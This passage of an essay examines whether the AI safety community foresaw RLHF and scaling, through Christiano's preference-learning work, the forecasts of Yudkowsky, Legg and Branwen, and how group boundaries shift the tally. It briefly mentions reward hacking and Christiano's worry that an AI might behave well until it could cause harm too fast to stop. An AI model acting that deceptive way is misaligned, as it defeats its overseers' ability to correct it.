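By the end of 2016 there was enough of this work to fill a survey. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues submitted *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017) that December, six months before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, and later revised it to include the new method. The other fourteen approaches in the survey's summary table are by other researchers. AI safety work also influenced the survey, which gives reward hacking as its first example of why reward formulas go wrong and cites Amodei and his co-authors for it. By the time the survey came out,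 the two communities were reading each other's work.

### What the 2017 paper added

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two of Akrour's later papers. In one of them, *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had already tried to choose the most informative behaviours to show the expert. Those papers dealt with small problems, and their methods required someone to choose in advance which features of the behaviour the reward could depend on. The 2017 method worked on robots with dozens of moving parts, and on Atari games without hand-picked features. It needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged clips of a second or two instead of whole performances.

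The academics agreed about what was new. Wirth and colleagues say the method "greatly improves on the scalability of the learning process", but complain that it needs a great many preferences. Earlier methods typically needed between 5 and 40 on simple test problems. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), another survey, describes the paper as extending existing preference methods to deep networks. In slides for a later talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour puts the 2017 paper in the same line of work as his own and treats "preference-based RL" and "RLHF" as names for the same thing. The change of name has probably helped people forget the older work, because a search for "RLHF" mostly turns up work from after 2017.

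The word "first" can therefore mean at least three things here, and each gives a different answer:

| Achievement | Who did it | Whose credit |
|---|---|---|
| First to propose it | Knox and Stone in 2008 for a model of the trainer's ratings; Akrour and colleagues and a second group in 2011 for preferences | Mainstream machine learning |
| First to make it work with deep networks | Christiano and colleagues in 2017 | AI safety, shared by OpenAI and DeepMind |
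| First to apply it to large language models | OpenAI researchers, in work they completed in 2019 | AI safety, OpenAI alone |

Each of these needs some qualification. Knox and Stone had predecessors, including a program called Cobot that learned from people's reactions in an online text world. One of the academic methods of 2012 already used a neural network, though a small one, so the second row depends on the word "deep". Other researchers extended TAMER to deep networks by September 2017, so that lead lasted a few months at most. Wirth's survey includes a 2012 system that learned to hold a dialogue from people's ratings, which applied human feedback to language, though without anything we would now call a language model.

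The third achievement, the step to language models, matters most to people who credit the community with foreseeing chatbots. It isn't in the 2017 paper, which is about games and robots. None of the DeepMind authors gets credit for it, and much of the credit goes to someone who wasn't one of the paper's authors.

### Christiano's reasons

That person is Geoffrey Irving, according to Christiano. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted in early 2023, Christiano says he had planned a version with language models for the first half of 2018. He and Radford had tried a prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising. Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, thought language models were the most important area to study and "had more conviction about that". Irving started the larger team that completed the first such project in 2019.

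Christiano also explains why he worked on human feedback. He has believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to evaluate what a model does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to run into serious trouble eventually, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. The more elaborate methods he hoped would fix these problems also needed models to learn from expensive human judgments. He therefore wanted to get the basic version working first, so that researchers could see how it failed and try to improve it.

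The 2017 paper sets out a research programme based on the view that learning from human preferences is worth developing. Someone could hold that view while expecting no company ever to use the method, and the paper does not predict that developers will train their models this way. Christiano and colleagues write only that it "would be desirable" for learning from preferences to become as easy as learning from a programmed reward.

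Christiano's account does, however, include a narrower prediction. He says that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. He thought it could be done, and the experiments confirmed this. But he adds that many alignment researchers had the same doubts. If the AI safety community gets credit for his correct prediction, their incorrect ones must count against it, and there seem to have been more of those. The incorrect predictions are also harder to count, because he doesn't name the researchers and few people publish their doubts about whether something is worth trying. All of this is Christiano's recollection, more than five years later, of what people told him.

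### Does the paper belong in a tally of predictions?

The best argument for including the paper is that people reveal what they expect by what they spend their time on. Christiano was writing about this approach in 2015, when by his account most people he spoke to dismissed it. He then took a job and spent years on it. That takes more commitment than posting a forecast on a website, and the experiments could easily have failed. He also picked language models as the most important place to use the method before GPT-1 existed, when there was little reason to. Leaving this out gives more credit to a spectator who guessed right than to someone who saw what was possible and proved it. It would also be odd to leave out human feedback but count OpenAI's scaling laws, which its researchers found by experiment too.

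However, making something happen is different from predicting it. OpenAI's safety researchers developed the method, applied it to language models and started putting it into production, so its success at OpenAI is partly their own doing. The strength of this objection depends on what would have happened without them. Christiano thinks it became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". A reader commented on his post that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own system for RLHF before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. If Christiano is right, he could have foreseen the adoption of RLHF, but his team's work made less difference. If the reader is right, the team deserves more credit for the invention and less for foresight.

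If building a method counts as predicting its success, the same rule must apply to Knox, Stone and Akrour, who did so years earlier, and the first correct predictions came from the mainstream. A fair count would also include the programmes that came to little. Christiano was more interested in a successor called iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help judge work too hard for them to judge alone. He planned to have a prototype with language models by about the end of 2018. By his own estimate, that schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic, as was the one for language models in general.

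The case against counting the paper itself as a prediction is stronger. The paper is an achievement, and the safety community can fairly claim a large share of it, but it contains no prediction about what developers would do. Christiano's earlier view that training on human judgments would prove practical should count as one correct prediction by one insider. It dates to 2015 if his blog posts from that year state it clearly enough, and to 2017 if they don't.

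## Early safety writers: Yudkowsky, Legg and Gwern

Most of the people credited so far took up AI safety late, or were working in mainstream machine learning when they made their predictions. It might be fairer to test the community by its early core, the people who wrote about dangerous AI when it brought neither money nor status. Almost any sympathetic list would include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Shane Legg and Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous essayist known as Gwern. Their records on scaling differ widely. Legg forecast it on his blog, Branwen dismissed it for years before becoming its best-known advocate, and Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he had been wrong about it.

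### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks

In 2007 Yudkowsky used neural networks as an example of a stale idea. He complained that people outside the field kept proposing them as the revolutionary alternative to AI based on logic, and that after three decades there was still no general intelligence. On 17 November 2008, in a post called "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (connectionism is an older name for neural network research), he explained backpropagation, which traces a network's error back through its layers to work out how to adjust each parameter. He thought it involved deeper mathematics than the logical systems did and worked well on many problems. But he wrote that neural networks had also been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, and in the comments he called himself "no fan of neurons".

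None of this is a forecast. Yudkowsky said in the post that decades of failure did not by themselves justify any conclusion about neural networks. He was arguing against people who thought the failure of logic-based AI proved that neural networks would succeed. MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's piece for LessWrong readers with a summary that described the two approaches as just two designs out of many.

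Three weeks later, Yudkowsky came closer to a view on scaling in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). He criticized plans for building AI without understanding intelligence, which he compared to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". Scaling is close to a pure case of such a plan. He knew someone who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and arrive as soon as people were willing to pay. His list of five plans included running the best neural network algorithms on very powerful computers. He thought two of the others, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would eventually work with enough resources. He didn't call the neural network plan impossible, but he compared researchers who worked without insight to medieval alchemists.

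Some of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed with him. One commenter expected that creating AI would take a little insight and a great deal of parameter tweaking that nobody would understand. In the discussion of a 2012 rerun of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, another objected that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that people didn't understand and that outperformed the alternatives. Both were closer to the truth than Yudkowsky was, but a tally of well-known names leaves them out.

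In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a March 2016 LessWrong discussion of DeepMind's victory at Go, a reader wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. The next year DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. Yudkowsky pointed out in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that it consisted only of neural networks, used no human games, and became superhuman in three days. He took this as support for his side of an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI could improve very suddenly.

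He could also have taken it as evidence for scaling. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, according to an OpenAI estimate that Branwen cites. (One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.) That is about half the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Yudkowsky was still sceptical of scaling in late 2021, well after GPT-3, and said he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI that weren't just "Stack More Layers". He publicly changed his mind in 2023, when he told Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had gone past the point where he thought the approach would stop. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He had expected progress to need more separate discoveries on the scale of the transformer.

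### Was it only a mistake about timing?

Branwen defended Yudkowsky that same year. He argued that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, but had got the timing wrong, as had Branwen and nearly every other LessWrong reader who had spent any time on neural networks. Legg was the only exception he allowed. Branwen thought it hard to convey how unimpressive the networks of 2008 were. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist in Switzerland who promoted his laboratory's networks tirelessly, had little better to show than a win in a contest to recognize handwritten digits.

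A reader replied that there had been more to notice. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Hinton had shown a network that compressed each picture of a handwritten character into a layer of a few dozen neurons and then tried to redraw it. The network learned this without labels, so its designers could train it on as much data as they liked.

Branwen treats Yudkowsky's mistake as one of timing, which is kinder than Yudkowsky's own account. Someone who is wrong only about timing expects the right thing to happen later, as Sutton did with Go. But Yudkowsky told Fridman that he had expected the approach to stop improving before it got as far as GPT-4, which is a mistake about what scaling can do.

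"Nearly every" also allows exceptions. In 2015 Jacob Cannell argued in the LessWrong post "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" that the brain is mostly a general-purpose learning system rather than a collection of specialized ones. Branwen later cited the post as support for the scaling hypothesis. Adding Cannell to the early core gives it another success, but anyone who adds him because he was right must also add the LessWrong readers who were wrong, and Branwen says there were many more of them.

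### The defence that he predicted danger, not the method

Yudkowsky's central claim has always been that people will find AI smarter than themselves extremely hard to control, whichever method produces it. In a chapter published in 2008, he objected to neural networks because users couldn't tell how a network made its decisions and its inventors hadn't been thinking about long-term safety. His "nightmare scenario" was that mature, powerful and public AI techniques would combine to produce unsafe AI, but couldn't be used to build safe AI without redoing decades of work.

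That fairly describes the worry many researchers have today, since they still understand only part of what happens inside a large network. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for it. But he presented it as a danger and gave no probability, so it is hard to score as a prediction that opaque networks would become the dominant approach.

There is some evidence that people around MIRI distinguished the fastest route to AGI from the safest one. In a conversation about MIRI's strategy, published as notes by Open Philanthropy (2013), one speaker said the easiest and fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasted this with what someone would build if they had been thinking about safety from the beginning. On this view, MIRI studied more mathematical designs because they might be safer, not because it expected them to come first. The speaker's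 guess about the method was reasonably good, although a kluge of many algorithms is different from one simple network made very large.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders add that if he had expected neural networks to succeed, he would have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous approach. His critics reply that he could have published a hash of his prediction, a short code computed from the text that would have kept it secret but let him prove later what it said. He isn't known to have done this for neural networks. He also publicly scorned them for years, and a wish for secrecy would explain silence better than scorn.

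A more serious weakness in the defence is that the method affects which safety research is useful. Anyone who wants to make AI safe has to guess what kind of AI people will build. In 2020, after GPT-3, one of Branwen's readers complained that much safety work would help with a hypothetical kind of AI rather than the kind people were building. Showing that another design would be safer doesn't help much if that design can't be ready in time.

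Yudkowsky's prediction of danger may still turn out to be right. On scaling, his posts from 2007 and 2008 are too vague to count as misses, though they would have discouraged anyone who took them as advice. He may have helped bring OpenAI into existence, as Altman says, but he told Fridman that he hadn't expected its method to get as far as it did, and that should count as a miss.

### Legg's thesis and forecasts

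Legg finished his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", at the University of Lugano in 2008. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who worked at the institute that Schmidhuber co-directed. Legg and Hutter had collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

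Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. No program can calculate K in general, so the formula is an ideal standard rather than a practical test.

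The formula defines intelligence without explaining how to build it, so it isn't a prediction about scaling. But Legg ended the thesis by discussing the consequences of superintelligence. He thought a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and he urged people to prepare for it. The Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, gave him a $10,000 prize. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong readers, he called AI his number one risk for the century.

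Legg published his predictions about scaling on his blog. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Gwern Branwen recalls Legg forecasting the first generalist system around 2019, the first roughly human-like agents with general abilities around 2025, and AGI by 2030. This fits what Legg wrote at the end of 2011, when he expected an impressive early version of AGI within eight years. He thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with an average estimate of 2028.

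Legg got these dates by extending the growth in computing power, using updated figures from Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had estimated how much computation the brain does and when computers would match it. They also assumed that people would discover the right algorithms once enough computing power was available. Moravec had added in 1998 that the first machines powerful enough would be supercomputers busy with physics simulations, so AI would have to wait until ordinary researchers could afford the hardware. Krizhevsky, then a graduate student, trained the 2012 image recognition network on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each.

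Legg's forecasts have held up well. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2025 several companies were selling general-purpose agents. His forecast for 2030 can't be judged yet. He was much bolder than Sutton, who in 2015 gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. Yudkowsky rejected Legg's way of forecasting. In 2021 he called estimates based on comparisons with the brain "the trick that never works" and gave Moravec as his first example, saying that Moravec had expected human-level AI by 2010. Readers objected that in his 1988 book Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain in 2010 and human-level machines to arrive about 40 years after he was writing.

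Branwen thinks Legg was partly right for the wrong reasons. He attributes about half of Legg's confidence to growth in computing power and half to excitement about discoveries in neuroscience, which Legg expected to show how the brain works. Little in modern language models comes from neuroscience. Legg therefore foresaw the gains from more computation but did not clearly foresee how few new ideas they would need.

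Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen writes that the company held a weak version of the hypothesis. It expected to need enormous computing power, but also to have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain. He thinks this is why DeepMind didn't make GPT-3, although Google could easily have paid for it. But the company's strategy doesn't prove what Legg himself believed, and he may have wanted to scale faster than his colleagues did.

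### As a safety thinker or as a machine learning researcher?

Legg fairly clearly based his forecasts on hardware trends and on the work of two futurists who were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. One of them, Moravec, welcomed machines as humanity's successors, as did Sutton. Legg would have reached the same dates from the same trends if he had thought superintelligence would be harmless, so his fear of AI did not improve the forecast. If anything, the forecast increased his fear, since someone who expects human-level AI within 20 years has more reason to worry about it than someone who expects it in 200.

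There is still a case for crediting AI safety. In the 2000s most academics avoided predicting human-level AI because earlier failed promises had embarrassed the field. People who worried about superintelligence were among the few who took such forecasts seriously, and they gave Legg an audience and a prize.

Legg was an insider by belief and association by 2011, even though his reasoning came from outside AI safety. The work rule excludes him at that date, because he was a researcher on the theory of intelligence who then started a company to build it. His work makes it a closer call by 2017, when he co-wrote the paper on human preferences. More facts about his life wouldn't place him in only one group, because he belonged to both.

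### Branwen's scaling hypothesis

Branwen wrote "The Scaling Hypothesis" after OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, so he can't get credit for predicting GPT-3. He says the model's performance surprised him. He had expected a somewhat smaller model, and he thought other companies' results suggested that the gains from scaling had begun to level off.

Branwen was most impressed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Nobody had designed it to do this. He took it as support for what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a design that is easy to enlarge, they can simply train bigger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well at everything in the data.

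Gwern's explanation starts with the task of predicting text one character at a time. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, the program's sentences start to make sense. People need about 0.7 bits. A model near that level has already learned the easy patterns, and can improve only by learning things like who is alive in a story or what happens to ice cream in a freezer.

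These later gains look tiny on average. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that can't tell whether "he" or "she" comes after "because" wastes one bit, or 0.014 bits per character over 73 characters. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it barely affects the model's score. Branwen concludes that the last fractions of a bit require most of what people call intelligence.

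A large network could in principle memorize its data instead. Branwen answers that memorizing works only while the data are limited. A network can store thousands of sums more easily than it can learn to add, but it can't store every sum on the internet. With enough data, a general method for adding becomes the simplest way to predict the answers. He admits that this argument did not fully convince him until GPT-3, because the necessary data might not have existed, or the networks might have stopped improving while they still performed poorly.

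He also tried to work out what would come next. He used OpenAI's formula for the loss,

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much, the loss would be 1.24, or 28% lower. Branwen compared this with a fall of about half from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he seems to have mixed up his units. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits, while the formula uses natural logarithms, in which GPT-2's loss was about 2.3. The real fall was therefore about 25%. A thousandfold increase in computation should bring a slightly larger improvement than the one that had astonished him, so his case was stronger than he thought.

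He didn't claim to know what such a model would be able to do, and he didn't think anyone else knew. He also knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear when they did. This limits the credit anyone can claim, inside or outside AI safety.

### How his own forecasts turned out

Two years later Branwen made a longer list of predictions in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), and he has since added notes on how some of them turned out.

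| Forecast | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would scale up by another 100 to 1,000 times | 2020 | Right |
| Few organizations would change course because of GPT-3 | 2020 | Wrong by 2022, when Google, DeepMind and Facebook were all building large models |
| Big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly | 2022 | Wrong after ChatGPT came out that November |
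| Somebody would get around to generating music | 2022 | Right |
| The largest vision models would no longer fall for adversarial examples | 2022 | Still unproven in 2025 |
| Automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden leap | 2022 | Right, though he offered it only as a possible surprise |

Branwen predicted more accurately what the technology would do than how companies would react to it. He calls the forecast about bad publicity his most important mistake. He records his misses next to the original predictions, which is unusual and makes him easier to score than most people in either group. But he has kept revising the 2020 essay, which now mentions systems from 2022 and later, so a careful count would need to use archived copies.

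### Where Branwen got the idea

Branwen credits the scaling hypothesis to "a few diehard connectionists", not to the safety movement. In the 2020 essay he names Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei. Elsewhere he lists only Schmidhuber, Moravec, Sutskever and a few others. Of the five in the essay, only Legg and Amodei had early ties to AI safety, and Amodei doesn't really fit. Branwen is describing people who could have foreseen in 2010 what the decade would bring, but Amodei says he only began to think AI was working after Sutskever's 2012 result.

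Branwen told Patel that he first came across the argument in the mid-2000s, in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. He thought it was magical thinking, and found it ludicrous that buying enough computers would make the right algorithm appear. The successes of 2012 made him wonder. Over the following years he kept reading deep learning papers with growing networks and datasets and a widening range of uses, and by GPT-2 he was asking himself whether Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had been right. He treated GPT-3 as the decisive test.

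Branwen says he followed Legg's blog because of his interest in transhumanism, LessWrong and AI risk. The safety community introduced him to the forecast years before most people had heard of it, although he didn't believe it at the time and most of the evidence that changed his mind came from mainstream research.

### The count depends on Legg

Suppose an early success means a public statement, made before the 2012 image recognition result, that growing computing power would bring general AI within a few decades. Legg made one, but Yudkowsky and Branwen did not. The early core therefore has one success among three people if it includes Legg, and none among two if it doesn't. These counts stay the same if the deadline is moved to May 2020, because Branwen was still waiting for GPT-3 to settle the question and Yudkowsky was still sceptical afterwards.

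Legg counts as an insider under the belief and association rules, but not under the work rule. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also did not class him as an AI safety researcher when it sorted the signatories of the January 2015 open letter. The early core had no successful predictions about scaling under that classification, which was made before anyone had a reason to argue over credit for language models.

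## How the tally changes with the boundary

Like Legg, most of the people credited with foreseeing scaling are insiders under one rule and outsiders under another, and several have since moved closer to AI safety. The table below lists the main figures from the five cases by date. Each cell gives the person's status on the date in the second column, then their status today.

| Person | What they foresaw, and when | Work | Belief | Self-description | Association |
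|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | Built agents that learn from a trainer's approval, 2008 | no → no | no → unclear | no → no | no → no |
| Legg | General AI from growing computing power, 2011 | no → borderline | yes → yes | unclear → unclear | yes → yes |
| Sutskever | Large networks with enough data will succeed, January 2015 | no → yes | unclear → yes | no → yes | yes → yes |
| Sutton | Methods that use more computation beat hand-built ones, January 2015 | no → no | borderline → borderline | no → no | yes → yes |
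| Musk | No known forecast about scaling, December 2015 | no → no | yes → yes | unclear → yes | yes → yes |
| Altman | No known forecast about scaling, December 2015 | no → no | yes → yes | unclear → unclear | yes → yes |
| Amodei | Speech recognition keeps improving with more data, December 2015 | no → yes | unclear → yes | unclear → yes | unclear → yes |
| Christiano | Training on human judgments is practical, 2017 at the latest | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → yes |
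| Hestness | Error falls predictably with more data, December 2017 | no → no | no → unclear | no → no | no → no |
| Kaplan and McCandlish | Language models improve predictably with size, data and computation, January 2020 | no → yes | unclear → probably | unclear → unclear | yes → yes |
| Branwen | Developers will scale up by another 100 to 1,000 times, 2020 | borderline → borderline | probably → probably | unclear → unclear | yes → yes |
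| Yudkowsky | Wrongly doubted that scaling would get as far as it did, 2021 | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → yes |

Christiano and Yudkowsky are insiders in every column at both dates, although Christiano becomes a doubtful case under the work rule if his prediction dates to January 2015, when he was a doctoral student with a blog. Knox, Stone and Hestness were not insiders in any column when they did their work. The only doubt about them today concerns their beliefs, because so many researchers now take the risk of extinction seriously that they may too.

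Whether Sutton counts as an insider depends only on which rule is used. The date at which the rule is applied matters a great deal for Sutskever, Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish, who all moved towards AI safety. Nobody in the table moved away from it, so applying the rules as of today can only add to the successes credited to the safety community here.

A difference of a few weeks in dating a prediction can change its entry in the tally. Sutskever gave his talk on large networks in December 2014 and posted his reasons the following January, just after the San Juan meeting. Under the association rule, he therefore counts as an insider if the prediction is dated to his post, but probably not if it is dated to his talk.

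### Between one and seven out of eight

Eight of these people made a correct early prediction, if a published scaling law counts as one: Legg, Sutskever, Sutton, Amodei, Christiano, Hestness, Kaplan and McCandlish. The count excludes Knox and Stone, who built a method but did not predict that developers would adopt it, and Branwen, who was not convinced until GPT-3. The number of insiders among the eight depends on the rule and the date. In the table below, the lower figure includes only people with a clear "yes", and the higher figure adds every doubtful case.

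| Rule | Insiders at the time | Insiders today |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 5 or 6 |
| Belief | 2 to 7 | 4 to 8 |
| Self-description | 1 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| Association | 6 or 7 | 7 |

If only clear verdicts count, AI safety gets credit for between one and seven of the eight. The lowest count includes only Christiano, who was right about human feedback. None of the seven people who were right about scaling was clearly an insider at the time under all four rules, although Amodei comes close if his prediction dates from 2020 rather than 2015.

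The belief rule gives the widest range because few of the eight left a dated statement of how worried they were. This is awkward, since the rule is the closest to what people usually mean when they say that those who worried about AI saw it coming.

These figures also depend on who gets a row. Hestness had eight co-authors at Baidu, all mainstream researchers at the time. Giving each a row would double the number of people with successful predictions and halve the safety community's share.

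### An example with invented numbers

Comparing rates requires also counting everyone who was wrong or said nothing. No list of these people exists for these predictions, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 4 of AI safety's 40 core members made a correct early prediction, as did 12 of 20 borderline figures and 40 of 2,000 people in mainstream machine learning.

| Where the borderline figures go | Safety's rate | Mainstream's rate | Ratio | Safety's share of correct predictions |
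|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the mainstream | 4 of 40 (10%) | 52 of 2,020 (2.6%) | 3.9 | 7% |
| In neither group | 4 of 40 (10%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 5 | 9% |
| All in safety | 16 of 60 (27%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 13 | 29% |
| In safety only if they were right | 16 of 52 (31%) | 40 of 2,008 (2%) | 15 | 29% |

Safety people have the higher rate in every row, but their lead varies with the boundary, from about 4 to 1 to about 15 to 1. A claim that they did 13 times better would mostly reflect how 20 people were classified.

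Safety leads under every boundary in this example because the core did well even without the borderline figures. If only one core member had been right instead of four, the core's rate would be 2.5%, just below the 2.6% of a mainstream that included the borderline figures. Moving those figures into safety would then give safety a lead of about 11 to 1. A shift this large is a realistic concern when the core is small. The three early writers have one success on scaling or none, depending on how one classifies Legg.

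The tally also depends on how many mainstream researchers are counted. Most of the 2,000 may never have considered whether scaling would work. If only 200 had expressed a view, including the same 40 who were right, the mainstream's rate would be 20%, twice the core's. Counting the borderline figures as safety people would put safety ahead again, at 27%. A fair comparison would also leave out safety people who never expressed a view, which would raise safety's rate too.

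The rate at which each group's members were right is useful to someone deciding whom to listen to next time. Each group's share of the correct predictions matters more for a history of the idea. If all the borderline figures count as safety people, a safety person was 13 times as likely to be right as a mainstream researcher, but mainstream researchers still made 71% of the correct predictions because there were so many more of them.

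### Admitting only those who were right

The last row of the table shows a different kind of error, which is to admit the 12 borderline figures who were right and leave the 8 who were wrong in the mainstream. This raises safety's rate only to 31%, from 27% when all 20 are admitted, because most of the borderline figures in the example were right. If there were 200 borderline figures and still only 12 were right, admitting them all would lower safety's rate from 10% to about 7%, while admitting only the 12 would still raise it to 31%. Admitting every mainstream researcher who was right as well would leave the mainstream with no correct predictions.

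Researchers can reasonably select people for having been right, as long as they then test them with new questions. Superforecasters, for example, are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) calls them an "outcome-defined minority". Similarly, anyone who counts Sutskever as part of the safety community because of what he wrote in January 2015 should judge the enlarged group on what he predicted afterwards, including his 2017 forecast that researchers would solve robotics within three years.

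### How both groups can improve at once

Reclassifying someone can raise the average of both groups, even though nobody's record has changed. Suppose three insiders and three mainstream researchers make ten predictions each. The insiders get 9, 8 and 4 right, an average of 7, and the mainstream researchers get 3, 2 and 1 right, an average of 2. If the insider with 4 correct predictions is counted as mainstream instead, the insiders' average rises to 8.5 and the mainstream average rises to 2.5.

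This is the Will Rogers phenomenon, named after a joke attributed to the American comedian Will Rogers that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. It happens when the person who moves scores below the average of the group they leave and above the average of the group they join. It takes someone with a mixed record, or several people moving together, because a person with a single prediction scores either 0% or 100%, which never falls between two groups' rates.

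Moving someone whose record falls between the two groups' averages from the stronger group to the weaker one makes both groups look better, so people are less likely to challenge the change. Moving the borderline figures in the invented example doesn't have this effect, because they were right more often than the average for either group. Whichever group loses them looks worse and has a reason to object.

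*The Will Rogers phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) described the effect in a study of lung cancer. Patients first treated in 1977 had better six-month survival than patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964, both overall and in each of the three main stages of the disease. But many of the later patients had new kinds of scan, which revealed spread that doctors would previously have missed, so doctors put these patients in a "bad" stage instead of a "good" one. They were worse off than the others in the good stage and better off than the others in the bad stage, so moving them raised the survival rate in both.

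Feinstein and colleagues then classified the patients by their symptoms, which new scans couldn't change, and found that the two cohorts had similar survival rates. Classifying people by their status on the day they made a prediction serves the same purpose, since nothing they do later can change that status.

### Fixing the groups before scoring

The most direct remedy is to decide who belongs to each group before anyone knows who was right. It is too late to do this properly for scaling and human feedback. Researchers could come close by asking raters to classify each forecaster from a dated biography that leaves out the forecasts, but the raters would recognize anyone famous. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did something similar by accident when it sorted the signatories of the January 2015 open letter. However, a fixed list preserves any mistakes in the original classification,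 including those caused by a poor rule.

Forecasting studies can decide at the start who belongs to each group. In 2022 a team led by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. To find experts, the organisers contacted groups working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They also posted *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* on the Effective Altruism Forum, which asked anyone interested to first answer questions about their views on existential risk. Two analysts independently assessed applicants' publications and work histories, and a third person settled disagreements. They classed 32 of the 80 experts as AI experts.

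That procedure prevented anyone from choosing the experts by their results, but it did not separate AI safety from mainstream machine learning, and an AI expert could belong to either. About 42% of all the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of all the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

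The first results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By then, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and competitions, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
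| AI's score on MMLU, the test of academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes, though they too expected slower progress than occurred. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. One possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI. If so, success on AI questions alone is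 weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

Dividing the participants by belief might not have separated them much on questions like these. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. A tally of short-range forecasts could therefore show little difference between worried and unworried people, even if one side is badly wrong about the long run.

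### Other studies, and where they draw the line

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that began in June 2025. It counts anyone as affiliated with effective altruism who endorses the movement or identifies with it, works on AI safety or global catastrophic risks, or has had funding ties to the movement, directly or through an employer. This definition combines three of the four membership rules. Read literally, it would include everyone at OpenAI, which received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. The researchers wanted an upper bound and say that the criteria "favor overinclusion".

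Even so, only 14% of the people they invited met the rule for having ties to the movement, compared with 28% of those who responded. The researchers corrected for this by giving that group less weight, which lowered its share to 12% and hardly changed the overall results.

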